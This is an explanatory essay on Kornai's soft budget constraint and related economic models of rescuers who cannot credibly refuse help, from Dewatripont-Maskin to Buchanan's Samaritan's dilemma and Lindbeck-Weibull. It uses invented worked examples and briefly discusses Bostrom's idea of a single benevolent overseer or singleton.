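# Soft budget constraints and competition under a benevolent overseer

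## What a soft budget constraint is and what failure does in a competition

An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects another body to cover its losses and acts on that expectation. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea in lectures at Stockholm University in 1976, with the state-owned firms of socialist Hungary in mind. Economists have since found the same pattern in banks, hospitals, local governments and sports clubs, under capitalism as well as socialism. An organisation has a hard budget constraint, by contrast, if it must shrink or close when its losses persist.

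In 1968 Hungary reformed its planned economy. Ministries stopped sending most firms compulsory output targets, managers gained a say in what to produce, and their bonuses came to depend on profit. Losses should then have had serious consequences, but firms that lost money year after year stayed open because the state made up the difference. Kornai recalls in *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe* (the Polish edition of a retrospective essay) that this observation started the research on soft budget constraints. A profit bonus gives managers a reason to seek profit but little reason to fear losses if the worst consequence is criticism from the ministry.

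### An expectation rather than an event

Softness is an expectation in the decision-maker's mind, according to Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, while a bailout is an event. Many people equate the two, and Kornai put a good deal of effort into correcting them. If a firm receives one rescue it never expected, its constraint was still hard when it mattered, because it made all its decisions believing it would bear its own losses. If a firm counts on help, spends accordingly, and goes under when no help comes, its constraint was soft until the day it closed. Softness therefore depends on what the decision-maker believes before committing money or effort. The outcome matters mainly because other organisations are watching and will form their own expectations from it.

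Softness also comes in degrees. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, ties it to a subjective probability: the likelier an organisation thinks it is that someone else will pay for its excess spending, the softer its constraint. Some invented numbers show why even a moderate probability matters. Suppose a manager can start a project with an even chance of gaining 6 million and an even chance of losing 10 million. On average it loses 2 million, and a firm that bears its own losses turns it down. If the manager puts the probability of a full rescue at $p$, the firm's own expected result, in millions, is

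$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)\cdot 10 = 5p-2,$$

which is positive as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.4. The project is as bad for society as it was before, but the firm now wants it. Economists call this moral hazard: taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss.

Expectations of rescue can be self-reinforcing, because each rescue gives the next organisation in trouble reason to expect one. Kornai's data on Hungarian hospitals illustrate this cycle. He followed 42 hospitals that were in severe financial trouble in mid-2002. The state or a municipality intervened at 36 of them that year, and all 42 survived until 2007, when the government became stricter and five were closed or merged. There had been two large rescue programmes, in 1996 and 2002, and 16 of the 30 institutions in the second had also been in the first. Kornai attributes the relapses to hospitals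 counting on the next rescue. They could also have happened because the national insurance fund paid these hospitals too little for the patients they had, so that any director would have run up debts. Such records show what the rescuer did, but the hospitals' expectations have to be inferred, which is a weakness of much of the evidence from real industries.

Insurance also shifts a loss onto somebody else, but it does not make a budget constraint soft in Kornai's sense. A firm that insures its warehouse pays a premium out of its own revenue, and the contract sets in advance which losses are covered and how much the insurer will pay. A careless firm can expect a higher premium next year, or no policy at all. The firm therefore still bears the expected cost of fires. A firm pays no premium for a rescue, and the amount it receives depends on bargaining after the loss, when a larger shortfall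 tends to attract more money. Moral hazard exists in both cases, but insurers can limit it with deductibles and exclusions, and they have a commercial reason to do so.

A more technical dispute concerns the word "constraint". In textbook economics a budget constraint is a rule of rational planning: a household with income $R$ cannot plan purchases worth more than $R$. Kornai instead treated it as a fact about behaviour, which differs from one set of institutions to another. Vahabi (2001), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, accepts this but argues that Kornai contradicted himself by then taking the hard constraint of an ideal competitive market as the standard of efficiency. The criticism seems fair, and it means that showing an organisation has a soft constraint does not yet show that closing the organisation would be an improvement. In one branch of contract theory that Vahabi cites, a soft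 constraint can even be the efficient arrangement for innovative work.

### Who rescues, why, and with what

A soft budget constraint requires a supported organisation and a rescuer able and inclined to cover its losses, such as a state, a bank, an owner or an overseer. Kornai stresses that the organisation in trouble depends on the rescuer's goodwill, rather than trading with it as an equal, and that both sides learn to behave accordingly. Organisations that answer to the same rescuer are also competitors if someone compares their results, whether or not they sell anything.

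Why would a rescuer pay? Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland, in their survey *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), distinguish six motives:

- A lender or investor has already sunk money in the project, and putting in a little more may recover more than walking away would.
- Politicians fear the votes or the unrest that mass dismissals would cost them.
- A paternalistic state feels responsible for its firms, much as parents do for grown children who cannot manage money.
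- Officials want to protect their own reputations, because a closure would expose their earlier bad judgement.
- The failure would spread to suppliers, creditors and banks that did nothing wrong.
- Managers of the failing organisation buy the rescue with bribes or favours.

Some of these reasons for rescue are good ones. A benevolent overseer, meaning a rescuer that counts the welfare of every competitor and everyone else affected among its own aims, would take no bribes and have no need to hide its mistakes or buy votes. It would still see that a half-finished project may be worth finishing, that a collapse harms bystanders, and that the people in the failing organisation are suffering. It would probably give their suffering more weight than any ministry would. In the 1970s the economist James Buchanan called the resulting trap the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a helper's readiness to help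 leads those who receive the help to do less for themselves.

An open subsidy is only the most visible way to rescue a firm. Kornai's list also includes forgiven or postponed taxes, cancelled or restructured debt, loans to borrowers an ordinary bank would refuse, and increases in state-controlled prices. Kornai, Maskin and Roland add protection from imports, which makes customers, rather than the treasury, pay for the rescue. Vahabi reports that after socialism ended, firms in several countries used an even less visible method. They stopped paying their suppliers and workers, and the courts let them. Adding up subsidies therefore understates how soft budget constraints are.

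A rescue can also save an organisation without saving the people who ran it. *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2017) observes that governments after the 2008 financial crisis fired chief executives and wiped out shareholders at the firms they bailed out. The people who had taken the risks therefore had something to lose, even though the banks survived. It is worth asking whose losses any rescue covers.

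### The two effects of failure

Economists give two main reasons for wanting losers to fail, and the two are easy to confuse. The incentive effect is the effort that competitors make because they fear losing. The selection effect is the movement of resources from worse projects to better ones when the worse ones close. Vickers (1995), in *Concepts of Competition*, uses much the same division to survey how competition makes production more efficient.

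A hypothetical example shows the difference between the incentive effect and the selection effect. A town owns two bakeries with equal budgets. The first baker makes 100 loaves an hour without trying hard and 120 with real effort, while the second makes 70 and 90. Neither knows beforehand who is the better baker. If the town always covers losses, neither tries hard, and the town gets 170 loaves an hour. If both believe that the worse bakery will close, both work hard, and the town gets 210. This gain of 40 is the incentive effect, and it occurs before either bakery closes. If the town then closes the second bakery and gives its budget to a branch that the first baker runs equally well, output rises to 240, and this further gain of 30 is the selection effect.

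The selection effect and the incentive effect can each occur without the other. If bakers love their work and would try hard in any case, the town's promise to rescue them doesn't reduce their effort, but the town still forgoes the 30 loaves that closure would bring. If two bakers are equally skilled, closing one bakery doesn't move its budget to a better baker, so the only benefit comes from the bakers' fear of closure. If the town shuts the worse bakery but pays its baker a full wage for life, it keeps the whole selection effect but may lose much of the incentive effect.

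The incentive effect depends on what competitors believe beforehand, while selection depends only on whether the rescuer actually moves the resources afterwards. The incentive effect is therefore exposed to a commitment problem, which is the inability to make others believe a threat or promise that one will later prefer to break. In Guriev's example, a lender wants to look tough beforehand but prefers to refinance once the borrower has failed, and the borrower can see this coming. An experiment on how hard people work when they expect help therefore provides evidence about incentives but almost none about selection, while a study of productivity after weak firms close may provide a lot of evidence about selection but little about incentives.

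The economists Carlin, Haskel and Seabright report British evidence that selection accounts for a large share of productivity growth in manufacturing. They count as selection both the gradual transfer of market share from weaker firms to stronger ones and the exit and entry of firms. This matters for a reluctant rescuer because a losing firm can release resources to a better one by shrinking, without having to close.

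### The dispute over origins

Economists disagree about why socialist firms had such soft constraints. Kornai mainly blamed paternalism, meaning that the authorities above a firm felt a kind of solidarity with it and would not let it go under. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* (2021) argues that the planning method itself was the stronger cause. Soviet-type planners used material balances, which were tables comparing the expected supply of each good with its expected uses, so that one firm's output was listed as another's input. On this account, a ministry that felt no solidarity with a loss-making steelworks would still have had to rescue it, because the factories waiting for its steel would otherwise have had to stop too.

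Popov (2020), in *A myth of soft budget constraints in socialist economies*, goes further and denies that soft budget constraints were pervasive. If the state had been covering everybody's losses, Popov argues, large deficits and high inflation should have followed. Yet the Soviet budget deficit in 1980–85 was only 1 to 2 per cent of GDP, and inflation, including hidden inflation, stayed below 5 per cent until 1987. Subsidies were large, but Popov sees them as industrial policy, which favoured some industries at the expense of others. These figures count against the idea that the state subsidised firms indiscriminately, but they don't establish whether managers expected to be rescued. A government can balance its budget by using the profits of successful firms to cover the losses of failing ones, and managers of the failing firms will still expect rescue. By Popov's own account, socialist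 enterprises almost never went out of business.

If budget constraints are soft mainly because a plan has no spare suppliers, an overseer could avoid the problem by keeping some spare capacity. If they are soft because of care for the people in the failing organisation, spare capacity will not help much, and a kinder overseer will find soft constraints harder to avoid.

### One overseer for the whole world

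In most economies, somebody is outside the rescuer's reach. Guriev notes that in a market, a private owner eventually bears the losses and loses their stake in a bankruptcy. In the Soviet economy, the state owned the lender, the borrower and any possible buyer of the assets, so it had to absorb the losses itself. The Soviet state still had foreign rivals, but in the limiting case nobody is outside the rescuer's reach.

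The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a world a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that rival powers cannot, such as arms races. He also notes that when one country among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and its neighbours' success may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because it has no neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies to reduce this danger.

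Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes this internal ecology in more detail. Bostrom worries that unchecked competition would favour efficient agents with none of the qualities that people value, and his remedy is a singleton that taxes some types of agent and subsidises others so that the valued types can thrive. Because it would have no external competitors, the singleton could choose something other than maximum output without penalty. This overseer both sets the rules of the competition and controls the money. Individuals of a subsidised type could still compete with one another, and the essay does not say what happens to those that lose.

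Proposals to preserve competition under a single benevolent overseer assume that losing would still matter. For that to be true, competitors must believe they could fail, or the overseer must actually take resources away from the worse projects, and preferably both. The overseer of Kornai's firms had limited funds and mixed motives, and was still unwilling to close them. Could an overseer with far more to give, and a sincere concern for everyone it governs, let a competitor fail, and would anyone believe beforehand that it would?

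## Models of a rescuer who cannot keep a promise to refuse

In economists' formal models of the commitment problem, competitors anticipate what a rescuer will prefer to do once someone has lost.

Schaffer's *The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship* (1989) applied this reasoning to a planned economy. In the simplified version in Kornai, Maskin and Roland's survey, a manager chooses whether to work hard, and the central authority then chooses whether to fund a rescue if the manager has slacked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm's output is worth 10, and that the manager loses 1 by working hard and 3 if the firm closes. If the manager slacks, the firm needs an extra 4 to deliver anything. A manager who believed that the authority would refuse would work hard, since 1 is less than 3. But once the manager has slacked, the authority can either pay 4 for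 output worth 10 or get nothing, so it pays. The manager foresees this and slacks. The authority ends up with 6, when hard work would have given it 10.

Better information does not help the centre refuse here, because the output is still worth more than the rescue costs even if the centre knows exactly how lazy the manager was.

A firm may even stay unprofitable on purpose to get a subsidy. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) describes a model by Segal in which a monopolist could cut its costs for free but chooses not to. Suppose the firm would earn 2 if it cut costs and lose 1 if it didn't, and society gains 8 if it keeps producing. A government that cares about society's gain will pay up to 8 to prevent closure. If the firm can bargain for half of that, it ends up with 3 after covering its loss, which is more than the 2 it would earn by cutting costs.

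### A project that nobody should have started

In Schaffer's model the trouble comes from a manager who dislikes effort. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that it can arise without any laziness, because some projects are poor from the beginning and only their managers know it. Events happen in this order:

1. A manager, who knows whether the project is good or poor, decides whether to apply for money.
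2. The lender, who cannot tell the difference yet, pays out 1.
3. A good project finishes. A poor one does not, and the lender now recognises it.
4. The lender either liquidates the poor project or pays another 1 to complete it.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the lender is a bank that seeks profit. Kornai, Maskin and Roland replace it with a rescuer that maximises welfare, defined as the sum of the project's monetary return, the manager's own benefit (reputation, experience, the pleasure of running something) and the benefit to everybody else. The figures below are invented and describe one poor project after the first outlay has been spent.

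| | Money returned | Manager's benefit | Others' benefit | Second outlay | Value after the fact | Value over the whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Liquidation | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

A benevolent rescuer compares the 0.6 it would get from a rescue with the 0.1 it would get from liquidation, and pays for the rescue. It ignores the money it cannot get back, so it is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Its choice is correct because a rescued project loses 0.4 over its whole life, while a liquidated one loses 0.9. The mistake was to start the project, and a cleverer rescuer faced with the same half-finished project would also pay.

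A lender that counts only money gets $1.1-1=0.1$ from a rescue and 0.3 from liquidation, so it liquidates.

Now consider the manager of a poor project who is deciding whether to apply. If $q$ is the chance of rescue, the manager expects

$$0.3q-0.2(1-q)=0.5q-0.2,$$

which stops being negative once $q$ reaches 0.4. The rescuer therefore does not have to refuse every time. If it refused a little more than 60 per cent of the time, managers with poor projects would stay away. But every refusal costs it 0.5 at the moment it refuses, and unless something else ties its hands it will rescue every time.

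Suppose that half of all potential projects are good, that each good one is worth 1.0, and that each poor one is worth $-0.4$ if rescued. If managers expect refusal, only those with good projects apply, and the average value per potential project is 0.5. If they expect rescue, all of them apply, and the average falls to $0.5\cdot 1.0-0.5\cdot 0.4=0.3$. If only a quarter of projects are good, the average with rescue is $-0.05$, so a rescuer that knows it cannot refuse funds no projects, not even the good ones.

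In this model, a rescuer loses nothing by committing to refuse if managers believe it, because those with poor projects never apply and it never has to liquidate anybody. A benevolent rescuer therefore has good reason to want to be bound to refuse. But Dewatripont and Maskin point out that termination deters nobody if managers still gain when the lender abandons their projects. In the example, a rescuer might liquidate poor projects but pay each of their managers 0.25 in compensation. That turns the manager's −0.2 into 0.05, so every manager with a poor project applies, and every poor project is liquidated at a loss of 0.9. This result is worse than if the rescuer had simply rescued everybody.

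### How much of this is due to caring

Kornai, Maskin and Roland say that paternalism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a soft budget constraint, although it makes one likelier. The example can show all of this if we vary only $M$, the money from a completed poor project. The lender that counts only money completes the project if $M-1$ exceeds 0.3, which means $M$ is above 1.3. The benevolent rescuer also counts a gain of 0.5 to the manager and others from completion and a loss of 0.2 to the manager from liquidation, so it completes the project if $M$ is above 0.6. Society would be better off without the project whenever $M$ is below 1.5.

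Caring about others is neither necessary nor sufficient for rescuing a project that should never have begun. A lender who cares about no one still rescues such a project when $M$ is between 1.3 and 1.5, while a benevolent rescuer liquidates when $M$ is 0.5. But the benevolent rescuer makes this mistake over a wider range, from 0.6 to 1.5.

A similar gap appears in Dewatripont and Maskin's original model, where the bank can supervise a poor project, at a cost, to raise its chance of paying off. Let $\Pi$ be the expected return after supervision costs. The bank refinances if $\Pi$ exceeds 1, the second outlay, but the project only repays both outlays if $\Pi$ exceeds 2. A project with $\Pi$ between 1 and 2 therefore gets its second payment even though it loses money overall. If the lender also counts the manager's benefit from completion, $E$, it refinances when $\Pi+E>1$, a condition more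 projects meet. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, extend this to a government that cares about jobs and the rest of society as well as profit, and find that it has even stronger reasons to refinance.

Shared control can soften a budget even when the lender is not paternalistic. Maskin describes a model by Li in which public ownership means that a project continues if either the bank or the project's manager wants it to. In the example with $M$ at 1.1, a lender that cares only about money would save 0.2 by liquidating. But the manager would lose 0.5 and would want at least that much to agree, so the lender pays for completion. An overseer that let competitors veto their own closure would be in the same position, even if it was not paternalistic.

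Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that soft budget constraints are the norm and that hard ones need explaining. They attribute hard constraints in market economies to the spread of capital over many lenders, which makes a second payment harder to arrange. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed a market socialism in which state-owned firms would respond to prices much as private ones do. Maskin and Xu build on Dewatripont and Maskin's explanation to argue that this would not have worked, because state firms competing for customers would still have a single source of finance, which makes the threat of closure unbelievable. If they are right, an overseer could have thousands of firms competing vigorously and still have soft budget constraints everywhere.

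### What the models take for granted

That conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else could make the single financier's refusal believable. Reputation is an obvious candidate, because a rescuer that expects many more applicants might let one project fail to deter the rest. Maskin, who helped to build the model, admits that the failure of reputation and other such devices is "simply assumed, rather than explained". The example has one project and no future, so it doesn't show whether a rescuer that lasts for centuries would behave the same way.

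The models also assume that managers look ahead and know whether their projects are good. A manager who mistakes a poor project for a good one will apply for funding whatever the rescuer threatens, and then a firm refusal only adds liquidation losses. Dewatripont and Maskin doubt that the rescuer could credibly threaten to save the project but punish the manager instead, since the project may need that manager to finish it.

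A soft constraint can also be better than a hard one. Dewatripont and Maskin add an excellent project that takes two periods, like a poor one, and that lenders cannot tell from a poor one halfway through. Good managers can choose between this and the quick project. To continue the example, let the excellent project be worth 2.0 after both outlays. If the rescuer always refuses, good managers choose the quick project, and the average stays at 0.5. If it always pays, they can choose the excellent one, and the average is $0.5\cdot 2.0-0.5\cdot 0.4=0.8$.

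Strictness can also be self-fulfilling. If lenders believe that most unfinished projects are poor, they refuse to keep funding them. Good managers then avoid slow projects, so most unfinished projects are in fact poor. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, this can happen even when nearly all managers are good.

How often a well-meaning rescuer breaks a promise to refuse depends on the sizes of the payoffs. In a model these are assumptions, and only evidence from real rescuers can show what the sizes are in practice.

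### Research that nobody can stop

In the models so far, somebody knows from the start whether a project is good. In research nobody knows this in advance, so the usual approach is to try many ideas and drop most of them. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, examine what happens when a funder cannot drop them.

In their model, as Maskin and Xu retell it, an idea goes through research and then development. During research the innovator learns whether the idea will be cheap or expensive to finish, but the funder does not. Suppose that research costs 1 and development costs 3. A cheap idea then brings in 6 on average, a net gain of 2. An expensive idea brings in nothing until the funder spends another 4, after which it also brings in 6, a net loss of 2. An expensive idea is best dropped right after research, when finishing it would cost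 7 more to earn 6. But an innovator who enjoys completing projects keeps quiet, and after development it costs only 4 more to earn 6, so the funder pays. If innovators expect the funder to refuse at that point, they drop expensive ideas after research, and the loss is only 1.

With equal numbers of cheap and expensive ideas, a funder that can refuse gains 0.5 per idea, and one that cannot gains nothing. The second funder's best response is to screen ideas beforehand with committees and expert reports. Let screening cost 0.1 per idea, including the delay, and let the committee judge both kinds of idea with the same accuracy:

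| Screening | Average gain if the funder can refuse | Average gain if the funder cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Committee right 70% of the time | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Committee right 95% of the time | 0.825 | 0.80 |

With the 70 per cent committee, the funder that can refuse does better without screening, while the one that cannot refuse needs the committee and loses 30 per cent of its good ideas as a result. With the 95 per cent committee, both funders screen and do almost equally well.

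Qian and Xu therefore expect soft budget constraints to do most harm where prior knowledge is poor and early research costs little. They use this to explain why centralised economies did so badly in computing but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. Maskin and Xu add that the physics behind aerospace was well understood from the start, whereas computer science had barely begun when the first computers were built. The contrast fits the theory, but nuclear and aerospace work also had the highest military priority, which could explain much of the difference.

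A centre that cannot stop a losing team also has reason to start fewer teams. An earlier version, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992), found that this effect is strongest for small projects with a high chance of failure, where running several attempts at once would help most. Markets waste money by duplicating research, but the ability to drop failing projects may more than make up for it.

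Guo, Huang and colleagues, in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, cite a count by Kornai in which 86 of the 87 revolutionary innovations made during the Soviet Union's lifetime came from capitalist economies. The count does not show how much of this gap, if any, was due to the inability to stop bad research, because there were other differences, such as the capitalist countries' greater wealth and the fortunes their inventors could hope to make.

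### How winners pay for losers

If there is no outside money, the successful competitors have to fund the rescues. In the earlier example, a rescued poor project absorbs 2 and returns 1.1, a loss of 0.9 in money. Suppose there is one good project for every poor one, and a good project's whole value of 1.0 is a money surplus. The rescuer can then balance its books by taking 0.9 from each good project.

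If nobody changes their behavior in response, this only moves money around. But suppose a good project succeeds only if its manager makes an extra effort that costs 0.2. The manager keeps 0.1 of the surplus, so the effort is no longer worthwhile, while the manager of a poor project still gets a benefit of 0.3. Guaranteeing poor projects therefore removes the incentive for managers of good projects to make the effort, even though they never expected to need a rescue.

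A similar commitment problem affects winners directly. Maskin and Xu compare the soft budget constraint with the ratchet effect, in which a planner who discovers that a firm can produce more cannot promise not to demand more. Managers who foresee this have a reason to hide how much they can produce, which makes it harder for the overseer to tell which competitors deserve the resources.

Rescues also crowd out newcomers. In a model by Berglöf and Roland that Maskin and Xu describe, a bank with limited funds must choose between refinancing old projects and starting new ones. It stops funding the old projects only if the new ones are good enough, in which case it does so even when refinancing would have been profitable. Soft budget constraints therefore tend to reinforce themselves, since poor managers who expect rescue lower the average quality of new applicants and make the old projects look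 better by comparison. A rescuer with unlimited funds does not have to choose, and Dewatripont and Maskin make the same point about a centre that can print money.

Consumers may also face shortages. Maskin and Xu report a theory of Qian's in which a government that cannot refuse money to bad projects keeps the prices of goods too low, so that shops and suppliers run out. Rescue money is of little use to a manager who cannot buy materials with it, so some bad projects never start. Households could still gain overall despite the shortages, because they no longer compete with those projects for supplies.

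### Politicians who buy jobs

A rival theory explains the same subsidies without a broken promise. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms*, assume that politicians want firms to employ more people than they need, because the extra workers and their unions provide political support. The politician subsidizes the firm in exchange for those jobs, and wants to pay the subsidy both beforehand and afterwards.

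Let $wL$ be the wages of the unneeded workers, $t$ the subsidy and $\alpha$ the share of the firm's profits that belongs to private owners. The Treasury owns the rest, so the arrangement costs it

$$T=\alpha t+(1-\alpha)wL.$$

Suppose the extra wages are 3. In a fully state-owned firm, $\alpha$ is 0 and the Treasury loses 3 in profits. In a fully private firm, $\alpha$ is 1 and the owners want a subsidy of at least 3 to take on the workers. The Treasury loses 3 either way, so it is puzzling that privatisation should change anything.

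In *A Theory of Privatisation*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1996) argue that politicians find it harder to defend subsidies to private firms than to waste the profits of state firms. Suppose that keeping the workers takes 3 units of money, and that their jobs are worth 5 to the politician. Each unit of wasted profit does the politician 1 unit of political harm, and each unit of open subsidy does 2. The politician will then keep the workers in a state firm, where the harm is 3, but will let a private firm lay them off, because subsidising their jobs would do 6 units of harm.

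Shleifer and Vishny reject the view that politicians are benevolent and merely badly informed. Air France and Olympic Airways were notoriously overstaffed, an Italian state steel company built plants that employed workers but never produced anything, and British governments kept open coal mines that everyone knew to be inefficient. These cases count against hidden quality as a general explanation, since nobody had to wait until a second period to learn that the mines were inefficient. They count less against Schaffer's model, in which the centre can know everything and still pay.

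A benevolent overseer has no votes to buy, so the political theory implies that it would not pay these subsidies. It would still have a commitment problem. An overseer that values the jobs for the workers' own sake falls between these cases. Maskin notes that if the government's extra aims in the political model reflect real benefits to the public, central control may be more efficient than leaving firms to maximise profit.

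The theories differ in how a rescuer would respond to a rule that forbade rescues. A rescuer with a commitment problem would welcome the rule in advance because it would deter poor projects, while a politician who is buying jobs would oppose it from the start.

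## Models of a rescuer who cares about the people it rescues

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the rescuer's concern for others worsens the commitment problem but does not cause it. Other economists, studying charity and family life, built models that start from this concern. They disagree about whether selfish people will exploit a helper who cares about them or start to behave well.

### Buchanan's Samaritan

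In his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, James Buchanan imagined a Samaritan who decides whether to help and a recipient who decides how hard to work. Each of them ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, reproduces the ranks for what Buchanan called the active form, with the Samaritan's rank first:

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
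|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, since 4 is better than 2 and 3 is better than 1. The recipient knows this and works less. The outcome is the same whoever moves first. A Samaritan who starts by refusing gets the recipient to work, but ends up with 2 instead of 3. The Samaritan needs a conditional threat to help only a recipient who works. A recipient who believed the threat would have to choose between 3 and 1, and would work. But a Samaritan faced with an idle recipient would rather help than carry out the threat.

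In the passive form, the Samaritan would prefer to keep the money if the recipient can manage alone, and helps only to prevent hardship. These ranks are invented to fit that description:

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now the order of moves matters. If the Samaritan can rule out help before the recipient decides whether to work, the recipient works and the Samaritan gets 4. If the recipient stops working first, the Samaritan helps and gets 2. Sescon likens the Samaritan's position to paying a ransom. A state that pays only when a firm makes losses roughly fits the passive form, while one that funds every firm each year and wishes they would try harder is closer to the active form.

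Buchanan's remedy was "strategic courage", the willingness to bear the distress of withholding help now in order to change how the recipient behaves later. Alain Marciano explains in ProMarket, an online economics magazine, that a Samaritan could find this courage either by weighing the present pain against the future benefit, or by following an ethic of responsibility and helping only those who make an effort, however hard it is to refuse the rest. Buchanan thought that modern people had become too soft to do either.

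Buchanan did not intend the ranks in the first table as amounts of satisfaction, but treating them that way shows how much the Samaritan loses by having the courage to refuse help. Refusing an idle recipient once gives the Samaritan 1 instead of 3. If the recipient then works in return for help, the Samaritan gets 4 instead of 3 in every later round, which makes up the loss after two rounds. Schmidtchen, in *To Help or not to Help*, is less hopeful about such punishment in a repeated game, and argues that of three possible solutions only handing the decision to an agent works.

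Sescon also objects that help does not always replace effort, and the dilemma arises only when it does. Surplus food aid might cut a farmer's working day from four hours to two, while a tractor and training might raise it to eight if the farmer has spare land. In data on Philippine households, Sescon finds that gifts and remittances generally substitute for work, but are associated with longer hours among people who already work hard. This objection matters more for grants than for rescues, because a rescue makes up for a shortfall that effort might have prevented, so it nearly always substitutes for effort.

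### Whether altruism causes the dilemma

Buchanan did not say why the Samaritan wants to help. Later writers often assumed altruism, but *Altruism and Strategic Courage* (Dughera and Marciano, 2022) shows that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma. An invented scoring shows why. The recipient's satisfaction equals the recipient's rank for the outcome in the active form of the dilemma. The Samaritan's satisfaction equals the recipient's satisfaction multiplied by a weight for altruism, minus 0.5 if the Samaritan helps. In the last two columns, the Samaritan also loses 3 from helping a recipient who makes no effort in return.

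| Outcome | Recipient | Samaritan with weight 2, no resentment | Samaritan with weight 2, resentment | Samaritan with weight 1, resentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help, works more | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Help, works less | 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| No help, works more | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| No help, works less | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A purely altruistic Samaritan faces no dilemma, because it most prefers that the recipient take the help and work less, which makes the recipient happiest. Buchanan's ranking appears only when the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who does not reciprocate. In the last column, the Samaritan cares half as much about the recipient and would refuse to help an idle one, since its payoff is 1.0 from refusing and 0.5 from helping. A recipient who knows this will choose to work. Dughera and Marciano likewise find that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely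 to show strategic courage.

It is also debatable whether Buchanan's equilibrium is a problem. Marciano (2022), in *Sado-masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, finds that a sufficiently altruistic Samaritan ends up there, but that the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither party can be made better off without making the other worse off. Marciano concludes that it "is not a dilemma at all". In the first table, the Samaritan's payoff can rise from 3 to 4 only if the recipient's falls from 4 to 3. According to the ProMarket article, Buchanan was troubled by the unequal relationship, in which one person makes all the effort.

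When a competitor slacks, its customers go without, and more successful competitors may have to pay for the rescue. A benevolent overseer that cares about their welfare therefore has a reason to place less value on helping an idle competitor, even if it doesn't resent being exploited. Buchanan's table leaves these people out because it has only two players.

### The accomplished fact

Caring can also lead to an outcome that is worse for both sides. Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, study two parties with overlapping concerns, such as two relatives who care about each other, a welfare office and its client, or two units of an organisation. One party can use up its resources early and rely on the other to make up the difference out of concern. Lindbeck and Weibull connect this to Kornai's soft budget constraints.

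In an invented example, an overseer and a competitor start with 30 each. The competitor consumes $c$ now and saves the rest. Later, the overseer decides how much of its own 30 to give the competitor, and both consume what they then have. Each values consumption by its logarithm, so doubling a small amount is worth as much as doubling a large one. The overseer gives equal weight to the competitor's consumption now, the competitor's consumption later and its own consumption later. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the amounts, so the overseer maximises the product of all three amounts, while the competitor maximises only the product of its own two.

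When the time comes to share, $60-c$ is left. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the overseer gives each side half. The competitor therefore gets

$$c\left(30-\tfrac{c}{2}\right),$$

which is largest at $c=30$. Spending one more unit now costs the competitor only half a unit later, because the overseer pays for the other half.

| What happens | Competitor now | Competitor later | Overseer later | Competitor's product | Overseer's product |
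|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor expects an equal split | 30 | 15 | 15 | 450 | 6,750 |
| Competitor believes a promise of exactly 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Competitor spends 30, overseer still gives only 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Competitor believes a promise of exactly 13 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 17 | 462 | 7,858 |

A promise of exactly 10 would give the overseer its best possible result if the competitor believed it. But once the competitor has spent the 30, the overseer gets 6,000 by keeping its promise and 6,750 by breaking it and giving 15, so it gives 15. The competitor foresees this and spends everything, because that gets it 450 instead of 400. The overseer's concern for the competitor makes the promise unbelievable, since an overseer that cared only about its own consumption would give nothing.

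If the competitor believes the overseer's promise to hand over 13, both sides do better than under the equal split that results without a promise. The overseer would break this promise too, this time by giving less than it promised. If the competitor spends only 21.5, 38.5 is left to share, and the overseer prefers 19.25 each, which means handing over 10.75 instead of 13. So the overseer can't credibly promise to be strict with a competitor that spends or generous to one that saves.

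Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory social security to reduce this problem between individuals. In the example, a rule that makes the competitor save 10 is enough. The competitor then spends 20, the overseer chooses to hand over 10, and everyone gets 20 without any promise. This works because savings are easy to check. A rule requiring effort would be much harder to enforce.

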